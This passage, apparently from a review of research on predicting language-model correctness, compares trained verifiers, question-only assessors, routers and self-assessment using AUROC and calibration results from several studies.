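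After training, an assessor's AUROC still depends on how its score is read out. When Hayes and colleagues asked a trained assessor to write its probability as a number, the AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.859 from its token probabilities and 0.878 from a probe on its internal activations. The written numbers did worse than the token probabilities partly because the assessor was trained only on the two answer tokens, never on writing a number.

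### The amount and variety of training data

Pinocchio reached most of its performance with far fewer than 32,419 training examples. In one test, the assessor trained on all the data had an AUROC of 0.896. An assessor trained on 5,000 examples reached about 0.86 (96% of that figure), and one trained on 2,000 reached about 0.82 (91%).

Adding training examples with images also helped on text questions. It raised the AUROC on text benchmarks from 0.690 to 0.731 with 500 text examples, and from 0.791 to 0.815 with 2,500. Strong models make many mistakes on image questions, so these questions are a good source of incorrect responses when hard text questions are scarce.

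The choice of subjects had a larger effect. In an earlier experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained assessors on responses from one of the three weaker subjects and tested them on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the training subject. An assessor trained on all three averaged 0.878, but this isn't a fair comparison because it was tested on responses from the same subjects it had trained on.

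The table gives a fairer comparison. For each subject, it lists the AUROC of the better of the two assessors trained on a single other subject, then of the assessor trained on both other subjects, and then of the assessor trained on all three.

| Subject being assessed | One other subject | Both other subjects | All three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.715 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
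| Qwen3.5 | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.873 |

Assessors trained on the two subjects other than the one being assessed had an average AUROC of 0.843. For the two GPT models, adding a second training subject raised AUROC by about 0.14, and adding the assessed subject itself helped little. For Qwen3.5, adding a second subject barely helped, and the assessor needed training examples from Qwen3.5 itself.

Adding a second subject also added training responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But the gains for the GPT models were much larger than the roughly 0.04 difference between training on 5,000 examples and training on the full data, so variety probably mattered too. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage. With the same total data, one assessor trained on eight subjects beat eight single-subject assessors by an average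 of 0.041 in AUROC.

Adding weaker subjects was especially useful. An assessor trained only on the 19,505 responses from Pinocchio's four strong subjects had an average AUROC of 0.649 on eleven models absent from its training data. Adding 4,584 responses from GPT-5-mini raised the average to 0.778, and adding the other two weaker subjects raised it to 0.814. The first addition increased the amount of data by less than a quarter, so quantity is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

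Weaker subjects make more mistakes for an assessor to learn from, and perhaps different kinds of mistakes. But the unseen models include old and small ones such as Mistral-7B, whose responses may look more like GPT-5-mini's than like those of the strongest models. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Where Pinocchio fails

Pinocchio's AUROC varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of maths, coding and reasoning questions, but only 0.653 on GPQA and 0.630 on MMMU. On the image questions from Humanity's Last Exam it was 0.557, but this figure is imprecise because it rests on 58 responses, of which only about 11 were correct.

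GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both require expert knowledge, so these results give the ability view some support. If a wrong answer looks the same as a right one to anyone who doesn't know the field, training on visible patterns won't help much. But how hard a benchmark is for the model answering it doesn't reliably predict where Pinocchio fails. Pinocchio did fairly well on SimpleQA, where only 21% of the responses were correct, with an AUROC of 0.773. It did poorly on MMMU, where 88% were correct.

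On Humanity's Last Exam, assessors were weak at telling correct responses from incorrect ones and gave low scores, as would be expected when only about 17% of responses were correct. At least half of the correct responses got scores below 0.2.

Confident mistakes were less common. Of the 1,953 test responses, 48 were wrong but scored above 0.9, and 68 were right but scored below 0.1. Many of the overrated responses came from image benchmarks, where a well-written response can misdescribe the picture. Many of the underrated ones were very short or unusually formatted, which again suggests that Pinocchio depends partly on how a response looks.

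Hayes and colleagues also used Pinocchio, which had trained only on whole responses, to judge single steps of a subject's reasoning. Its AUROC fell to 0.53. An assessor can therefore be informative about final answers but close to useless for finding the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### New subjects and new domains

On thirteen models absent from its training, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored them without being given their names, and under the same condition it reached 0.850 on familiar models. On GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio's training, its AUROC was 0.804. Discrimination therefore carried over well to new models, including a much stronger one.

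Calibration carried over less well. When Hayes and colleagues pooled the results from four open models, the ECE was 0.259, more than twice the 0.107 of the main test. A different base rate may be part of the reason. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered only 21% of the 700 hard questions correctly, while about 52% of the responses in the main test were correct. An assessor that can't see which model it is scoring has no direct way to adjust for that difference.

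A small number of labels was enough to correct most of the miscalibration. The researchers fitted a recalibration rule to 100 labelled responses from each model and tested it on the rest. Isotonic regression lowered the pooled ECE to 0.058, and a two-parameter rule lowered it to 0.076. The original scores already ranked the responses well, with an AUROC of 0.810, so they mostly needed rescaling.

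Assessors sometimes did worse on new kinds of question. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of training, the average AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the ones they had kept, but the training set still contained benchmarks from related fields. When they left out whole domains, the pooled ECE rose to 0.271 and discrimination worsened. Using about 100 labels from the missing domain lowered the ECE to 0.050 but did not restore the lost discrimination.

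Training on relevant examples improved discrimination on a more distant task. Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to decide whether computer-generated images matched their descriptions. Its AUROC was 0.736 without training on that task and 0.953 after further training on labelled images from other image generators.

### Training a verifier to use the whole scale

Pinocchio's main comparison does not test the same model before and after training, but Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) do so in *Calibrated Reasoning*. They trained a verifier, based on the language model Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. The verifier reads two solutions to the same problem, writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10.

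Before training, Qwen3-8B gave most solutions a 10, the top rating, and about half the solutions at each rating were right. Training spread the ratings over much more of the scale, and solutions with higher ratings were then right more often. The ratings also became better calibrated and varied less between repeated judgments.

A spread of ratings can increase the reward even though each solution is labeled only right or wrong, because the reward depends on the probability each rating implies. Garg and colleagues converted a rating v into a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The reward for a solution was the logarithm of that probability if the solution was right, and the logarithm of one minus the probability if it was wrong. The reward for a pair was the sum of the rewards for its two solutions.

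As with ordinary log loss, the expected reward is highest when the probability in the formula equals the real chance p that the solution is right. The best rating is therefore (p − 0.1) / 0.08, within the limits of the scale. It is 5 when p = 0.5, 7.5 when p = 0.7, and 10 when p is 0.9 or more. Dividing an ideal rating by 10 therefore tends to give a number slightly more extreme than the probability the rating represents.

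Training hardly changed Qwen3-8B's ability to solve problems. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a maths competition, its accuracy was 77% and 66% before training and 78% and 68% afterwards. Its ratings as a verifier improved much more. Qwen3-8B could already solve most of these problems, so before training it seems to have left much of that ability unused when rating answers. This strongly supports the training view, at least for problems the assessor can solve.

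In the same study, scores moved to the middle of the scale during training when Garg and colleagues added coding problems to the maths problems. The verifier's outputs often hit the length limit, and its ratings gathered around 5. The researchers suggest that it had difficulty judging such hard problems in the space allowed. Under the reward formula, 5 is also the best rating for a verifier that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones and has seen both equally often.

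To fix this, they doubled the length limit to 16,384 tokens, used larger batches, added a small reward for more varied outputs and removed the hardest problems. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which one mattered. Removing hard problems also makes the task easier, so it could spread the ratings without improving the verifier. The episode shows that training with a suitable loss can itself produce scores near one half when the task is too hard.

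The test researchers use to choose a trained assessor also matters. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes two verifiers for coding agents. The verifiers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one had about a third of the other's expected calibration error (ECE) and consistently gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failed ones. Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, so a verifier can do it well even if its scores can't be used with a threshold to decide which answers to accept.

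### Mistakes unlike those in the training data

An assessor may learn to detect only the mistakes that appear in its training data. *ProofVerifier* (2026) provides some evidence of this for mathematical proofs. It compares two verifiers built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on a varied collection of proofs and the other on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. The verifier trained on human-labelled proofs did better on a test set from the same source as its training data but had a lower average across two test sets.

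*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measures the problem more directly. Its verifier learned through reinforcement learning to tell correct program repairs from incorrect ones. The test used four kinds of incorrect repair, each less like the training data than the one before.

| Source of incorrect repairs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Methods of introducing errors used in training | 91% |
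| Methods left out of training | 84% |
| A program generator left out of training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes by independent systems | 74% |

The verifier accepted 78% of correct alternative repairs in the last of these tests, so its yes-or-no verdicts on natural mistakes had an AUROC of 0.76. That is real discrimination, but the 91% for familiar errors would be a poor guide to how many mistakes the verifier misses in practice.

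## How much the question alone reveals about success

Two studies from early 2025 seem to disagree about how much a question alone reveals about whether the subject will answer it correctly. In one, most question-only assessors did little better than chance, and in the other, the best ones had an average AUROC of 0.84. If the question contains little evidence of success, a question-only assessor can't be useful however it is trained, but if the evidence is there and simple assessors extract it badly, a better description of the question should raise the AUROC.

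### PredictaBoard's 492 pairs

The discouraging result comes from PredictaBoard, a benchmark that Pacchiardi and colleagues released in February 2025. They turned the text of each MMLU-Pro question into numbers in four ways: counts of words or short word sequences, Word2Vec, FastText, and a newer embedding model from OpenAI. Word2Vec and FastText are older methods that learn a list of numbers for each word from large amounts of text. On each representation, they trained three classifiers as assessors: two versions of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They did this for 41 language models, which made 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of language model and assessor.

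The few good pairs had an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that an assessor that always predicts the subject's average accuracy gets 0 and a perfect assessor gets 1. No text representation was consistently better than the others.

The researchers also tested the same assessors, without retraining, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult questions of other kinds. The assessors performed worse, especially in calibration, and the pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro did not do best on the new questions. So some of what the assessors had learned was specific to MMLU-Pro.

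One of the best pairs was GPT-4o and an assessor that used logistic regression on the OpenAI embeddings. The wrong answers that this assessor scored highest were to short questions, many of which looked straightforward. The right answers that it scored lowest were to very long questions, often about law or engineering. Two of these had scores of 0.35 and 0.36, which are not confident predictions of failure. The assessor seems to have learned which kinds of question are usually hard, but that is weak evidence about any single question.

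### Accuracy-rejection curves

PredictaBoard's main measure is the share of questions that a user could safely leave to the subject. The user rejects every question with a score below some threshold. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how the subject's accuracy on the remaining questions changes as the user raises the threshold and rejects more questions.

In an invented example, 100 questions are split into five groups of 20. The subject's chance of success on each question is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the five groups respectively, and the assessor's scores equal these chances.

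| Questions accepted | Share rejected | Accuracy on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.5 |
| Scored 0.3 or more | 20% | 0.6 |
| Scored 0.5 or more | 40% | 0.7 |
| Scored 0.7 or more | 60% | 0.8 |
| Scored 0.9 | 80% | 0.9 |

A user who tolerates errors on 20% of the accepted questions can use 40 of the 100 questions. At a tolerance of 10%, the user can use only 20, and at 5%, none. A different question-only assessor wouldn't help, because this one already gives the exact chance of success on each question.

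In PredictaBoard, the best pairs of subject and assessor had a fairly large usable region at a 20% error rate, but it was drastically smaller at 10% and 5%. At stricter tolerances it was close to zero for every assessor. This is partly because even the most accurate subject got about 25 of every 100 answers wrong. An assessor that never rejected a right answer would still have to reject 7 of those 25 to meet a 20% tolerance, 17 to meet 10% and 22 to meet 5%.

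The usable region depends on the subject as well as the assessor. If a subject is right 85% of the time, a user who tolerates 20% errors can accept every answer, even with an assessor that gives every question the same score. The best subject-assessor pairs in PredictaBoard all had subjects in the top quarter for accuracy. AUROC is therefore the better measure of how much an assessor has learned from the question.

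### Rating what a question demands

The more encouraging result comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in March 2025 and later in *Nature*. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, five concern knowledge of different fields, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much time it takes.

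Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and with each step up, roughly a tenth as many people could meet the demand. For example, a puzzle about a character's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a random guess would be wrong, so a question with ten options gets 90. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's demand ratings agreed well with those human raters reached after discussion.

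For each of 15 subjects, the researchers trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on these 19 ratings and the subject's past successes and failures. Each tree splits the questions on one rating at a time, for example into those above and below level 3 for logical reasoning, until each group contains questions with similar demands. A tree's score for a new question is the share of questions in the matching group that the subject answered correctly. The forest's score is the average over its trees.

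The researchers compared this assessor with a random forest that used the average of a question's GloVe word vectors, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table shows averages that give more weight to the more accurate subjects.

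| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC | ECE | New tasks: AUROC | ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did, though its scores were less well calibrated. The ratings had a higher AUROC on new tasks, and their lead grew on new benchmarks, where the word vectors did slightly worse than chance. All three assessors started from the same questions, so the word vectors failed on new benchmarks because they didn't capture the useful information in the questions.

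An AUROC below 0.5 can also result from testing an assessor on whole benchmarks left out of its training data. Suppose a subject is right 90% of the time on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size, and an assessor with no useful features returns the average accuracy in its training data. It gives every question a score of 0.5 when the easy benchmark is left out, and 0.9 when the hard one is. Pooling the scores gives an AUROC of 0.26. If the researchers pooled scores this way, the word vectors may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

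GPT-4o was the most predictable subject on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.882. This may be because the researchers removed questions on which two graders disagreed about its answer, which probably made its results less noisy than those of other subjects. Having GPT-4o rate the questions could also have made its successes easier to predict, but this is a less likely cause because it was also the most predictable for the other two assessors, which didn't use its ratings.

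### Why the results differ

Better features can't explain most of the gap between the studies. The GloVe vectors are no more sophisticated than PredictaBoard's representations, yet the assessor using them reached an AUROC of 0.805 on familiar tasks. The choice of language models can't explain it either. Both studies included the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which the GloVe assessor had an AUROC of 0.852, while even PredictaBoard's best pairs only reached about 0.7.

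The main difference is probably the test set. PredictaBoard's main results come from MMLU-Pro alone. The other study mixed 63 tasks, from olympiad maths to predicting chemical reaction products, and only about a third of its questions came from MMLU-Pro. If a subject model does much better on some tasks than on others, an assessor can get a high AUROC by recognising the task. Similarly, a score based only on which benchmark a question came from would do fairly well on Pinocchio's test set.

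Some of the results suggest this kind of shortcut. An assessor that used only unusualness, time and unguessability had an average AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, about 70% of the advantage over chance achieved with all 19 ratings. These three ratings measure little of the skill or knowledge a question requires, but they help distinguish a short multiple-choice question from an open-ended olympiad problem. On new benchmarks their AUROC fell to 0.644, compared with 0.747 for the full set, so the other ratings added information that remained useful there.

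A narrow range of difficulty lowers the AUROC even if the assessor is as good as possible. The next table uses the groups from the earlier example, with the assessor's scores equal to the true chances of success. Only the choice of questions changes between tests, and the groups in each test are equally large.

| Chances of success in the test | AUROC | Brier score | Usable region at 20% errors |
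|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 50% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.170 | 40% |
| 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.223 | 0% |
| 0.5 only | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0% |

Removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.68, roughly the gap between the two studies. This shows that a very good assessor can have an AUROC near 0.7, though it doesn't prove that MMLU-Pro has such a narrow range of difficulty for these subjects. Testing the demand-based assessor on MMLU-Pro questions alone would be a direct check.

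The same effect can make very accurate subjects hard to predict. If a subject has a 0.85 chance of success on half the questions and 0.95 on the rest, a predictor that gives exactly these chances has an AUROC of only 0.64. *General Scales* suggests that a shortage of very hard questions limited AUROC for its strongest subjects. For OpenAI's o1, which was right 84% of the time, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o it fell less, from 0.882 to 0.826.

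Weak subjects seem to cause a different problem on MMLU-Pro. In PredictaBoard, assessors reached a high AUROC only for subjects with high accuracy. For low-accuracy subjects, no assessor beat a constant score on Winkler's measure, and the richest text representations did worst, which suggests the assessors were fitting noise. Many of these subjects' successes may have been lucky guesses among the options, which no assessor could predict. But weak subjects aren't always this hard to predict. Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, answered only 10% of the questions in the mixed set correctly, and the demand-based assessor still had an AUROC of 0.786.

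*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) also suggests that success on MMLU is unusually hard to predict. It trained small classifiers on language models' internal activations to predict the models' success on several benchmarks. The classifiers separated successes from failures better on BIG-Bench Hard and on HumanEval's programming tasks than on MMLU.

Cleaner data may also explain some of the gap. The demand-ratings study removed questions that GPT-4o marked as very ambiguous or subjective, or as having a wrong reference answer. Such questions add failures that have little to do with difficulty.

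### How much remains to be extracted

The question may contain much more information than these assessors used. Nine of the 15 subjects in the demand-rating study ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. For these subjects, the question nearly determines whether the answer will be right, so an assessor that knew everything about the subject could have an AUROC close to 1.

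The demand-based assessor had an AUROC between 0.774 and 0.882 for these nine subjects on familiar tasks. For the six that ran with more randomness, the range was 0.781 to 0.860. Since the two ranges are similar, randomness in the answers is unlikely to be the main limit on the assessor. It lacked detailed information about how each subject would handle each question, and getting all of that information might take as much computation as running the subject.

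In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated two Qwen maths models' chances of success on school maths competition questions by running each model 50 times per question. They then predicted these chances from the words in the question, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The rank correlation between the predictions and the estimates was 0.47 for both models. With 50 attempts per question, the estimates contain fairly little noise, so a perfect predictor would have done far better. The predictor learned from only 640 questions, so a larger training set might have helped.

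The same method was much better at predicting how hard the questions were for human students, with a correlation of at least 0.72. The wording therefore contained a lot of information about general difficulty, but that information was only a partial guide to which questions a particular model would get wrong.

Predictions from a question's wording also got worse when the model answering it reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, would be right. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the AUROC of the word-based predictor from 0.68 to 0.58. Longer reasoning probably fixed many failures on problems that looked hard, so the remaining failures had less to do with the question's wording.

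### Predicting success before answering

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict their own success before answering. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, this worked satisfactorily but had trouble with new tasks. The later question-only assessors had the same weakness, although the demand ratings reduced it.

*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Without further help, the smaller models usually did no better than random guessing. Giving each model a report card with its most common rating on each of five datasets improved prediction accuracy by up to 55% on average across the datasets. Fine-tuning the smaller models improved it by up to 52%.

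The small models were missing basic facts about their own record on each kind of question, which the report card supplied. Those facts can make predictions much more accurate, but they don't help tell easy questions from hard ones within a dataset. A model that simply followed the report card would predict the same rating for every question in the dataset.

Predicted success can also reduce costs by routing each question to a suitable model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Their router picks the option with the highest value of

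p − λc,

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The predictions come from classifiers that read each model's activations after it has processed the question but before it answers, so the router has access to more than the text.

On MATH, the router matched the most expensive option's 92% accuracy for about 70% less. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75.

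Savings like these don't always require good predictions about individual questions. On GSM8K, the router chose a 7-billion-parameter maths model that was right 94.5% of the time and cost $0.34, while the most expensive option was right 94.4% of the time and cost $2.40. A user could save as much by sending every question to the cheap model. On MATH, however, the router offered a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single option, so its predictions were useful.

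Routing on the question can also add nothing. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) tested routers on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. One router used only the question's category, and another also used six features of the question and its answer options. At the two accuracy targets both routers had met in development, they sent every held-out question to the same model, Claude Haiku. The researchers later tried routing between two stronger models, but the routers missed the target of 32 correct answers out of 40, and the researchers stopped before collecting new questions.

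### Two answers to the same question

A question-only assessor assigns the same score to every answer a subject gives to a question, so it can't rank those answers. Even a perfect one is therefore no better than picking an answer at random in best-of-N sampling.

If the assessor also receives the subject's name, it can give different scores to different subjects' answers to the same question, such as 0.8 for one model and 0.6 for another, which is what a router needs. But it would still score the first model's answer higher when that answer is wrong and the second model's is right.

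## Whether the answering model knows something outsiders cannot see

An assessor that sees only the question has little information about how a particular subject will handle it. Some of that information may exist only in the activations the subject computes as it processes the question. For example, the activations might show whether the subject has retrieved a fact from memory or is about to guess. If so, an outside assessor discriminates weakly partly because it can't see these activations, and training can't supply the missing information.

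To test whether the subject knows something outsiders cannot see, it is better to keep the questions, labels and training method the same and change only the model that supplies the activations. Comparing the subject's stated confidence with an assessor's score is a weaker test because the two differ in training, size and format as well as in access.

### The subject's activations and other models' activations

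Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using each in turn as the subject. All three models were given every question, and the researchers recorded their activations at the question's last token, before any answer. For each subject, they trained one logistic regression on each model's activations, and another on those of an embedding model of similar size, to predict whether the subject answered correctly.

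Three of the datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotPotQA without its supporting passages), and two tested maths (MATH and GSM1K). The subjects always output the most probable next token, so randomness couldn't make the correctness of their answers harder to predict.

On the full test sets, the subject's own activations had no general advantage over other models' activations. In a further run that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the layer-averaged AUROC on the factual sets was between 0.014 lower and 0.021 higher with the subject's own activations than with the best other model's. Only Gemma had a clear advantage, and its activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better. On GSM1K, the best other model's activations gave a higher AUROC for all four subjects, by 0.011 to 0.025.

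### Why agreement hides private knowledge

These results don't rule out that the subject has private evidence. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. If another model's activations predict its own success, they will therefore predict the subject's success fairly well too.

Suppose the answering model and an outside model each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40 questions, both are wrong on 40, and only one is right on each of the other 20. Suppose also that we can tell from the outside model's activations exactly which questions it will get right, but that they contain no information specific to the answering model. Using these activations to predict whether the answering model will be right gives correct predictions on 80 questions and an AUROC of 0.80.

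Now suppose the subject's own activations give a yes-or-no prediction of its success that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the models agree. Over all the questions, this prediction has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the outside model's. But on the 20 questions where the models disagree, the outside model's prediction is always wrong and has an AUROC of 0, while the prediction from the subject's activations still has an AUROC of 0.80.

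Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on all the questions but tested them only on disagreements. In the main experiment, the subject's own activations did better in all nine combinations of three subjects and three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect 1. In the run with Qwen-3-32B, the advantage for the three original subjects was 0.015 to 0.034 and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases.

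The percentages also imply the AUROCs. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1, so the best other model had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own activations about 0.53. At the best layer, the figures were about 0.48 and 0.56. Over all TriviaQA questions, they were about 0.73 and 0.75 averaged over layers, and 0.75 and 0.78 at the best layer. The private evidence seems real but weak, and most of the useful signal is available to other models.

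The test on disagreements also overstates how much an assessor would gain from access to the subject. As in the example, anything an outside model's activations reveal about its own success lowers its score on this test. On the full mixture of questions, which an assessor would face in normal use, the advantage in the run with Qwen-3-32B was at most about 0.02 averaged over layers and 0.03 at the best layer.

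For maths, the subject's own activations had no advantage even on disagreements. On MATH they were behind by 0.004 to 0.011, with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of the original models. GSM1K had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair, so its results are much less precise.

The difference probably arises because models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the subject's advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, roughly where other research locates fact retrieval. On MATH, it stayed near zero in every layer.

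### Models trained to predict themselves and each other

Xiao and colleagues tested for private knowledge by fine-tuning two whole language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They trained each model to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and whether the other model would. Each training set had about 10,000 labelled examples, and the score was the probability the predictor gave to "yes". One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answering model's response.

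| Subject | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the response was included, Qwen predicted better than Llama for both subjects. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

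If one model is a better predictor in general, averaging over the two models being predicted cancels that advantage. With only the question, Qwen scored 0.031 higher than Llama at predicting Qwen, and Llama scored 0.006 lower than Qwen at predicting Llama, so self-prediction had an average advantage of about 0.01. When the predictors also saw the response, self-prediction had an average disadvantage of about 0.02. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B gives an advantage of about 0.01 without the response and a disadvantage of about 0.01 with it. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they make a large private signal unlikely.

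Without training, the choice of predictor mattered much more than whether it was judging its own answers. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting whether each model's answers were correct. On Gemma3-4B's answers, Gemma3-4B itself had an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B had 0.822. Qwen3-8B's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the other models' answers.

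An assessor trained on the records of eight models could match or beat self-assessment. This assessor, based on Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained P(True) score. Much of that gap comes from training rather than from which model is judging. But the assessor also did better on Qwen3-8B's answers than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835.

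The assessor's advantage extended to subjects outside its training data. On Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, while an assessor trained only on Phi-3-mini's record scored 0.853. On Qwen3-32B, the general assessor scored 0.877, the subject-specific one 0.876, and the subject's own P(True) 0.861. A strong model can therefore assess its own answers well, but a smaller outside model could match it.

### One model's confidence and the pooled confidence of many

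The answering model might also have private evidence that it can report when asked. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for such evidence in 20 language models on six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could solve a problem and separately tested whether it did.

For a few representative models, they asked the confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's own score. They compared this with a pooled score, which averaged one yes-or-no reply from every model. The table shows how well each score predicted whether the representative model answered correctly.

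| Benchmark | Subject | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, pooled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, no passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, no passages | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

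The pooled score was better in every case except MMLU-Pro, where the two were nearly equal. This doesn't rule out private knowledge, because pooling different models also removes mistakes that a single model repeats however often it is asked.

A more direct test compares pairs of models. If models have information about their own abilities that outsiders lack, then when one predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should succeed more often. Moran and Whiting measured this relationship with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The average was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and the relationship disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

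MATH was an apparent exception, with an average of 0.072, but the effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason at length and the other hadn't. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. This makes their confidence more accurate, but an outside assessor can also solve the problem first.

Newer models show the same reliance on shared knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one test, the models saw the exact questions and predicted their own success rates on different groups of those questions. The average correlation with the real rates was 0.43. It was 0.40 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, 0.62 for the average of the other models' predictions about themselves, and 0.83 for the other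 models' measured results.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in these success rates was specific to the model. The models had little private information to report, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they could report it if they had more.

Some studies do find that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own responses did so more accurately than other models trained on the same responses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. This advantage does not necessarily extend to predicting correctness, because a model's internal state determines what it will answer, but whether that answer is correct also depends on facts outside the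 model.

### Self-assessment can be just as flat

Models often score near chance even when they assess their own answers, so being external is probably not the main cause of such scores. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, had models answer questions about Wikipedia tables and then asked them whether their answers were correct.

| Subject | Accuracy | Mean P(True) | ECE | AUROC |
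|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.745 | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.668 | 0.582 | 0.282 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.716 | 0.614 | 0.281 | 0.568 |

All three average scores were closer to one half than the model's accuracy was. For Gemini, the ECE is almost equal to the gap between accuracy and mean score, as it would be if the scores clustered near one half. For the other two, the ECE is about three times the gap, so many of their scores must have been too high and many too low, rather than clustered near the mean.

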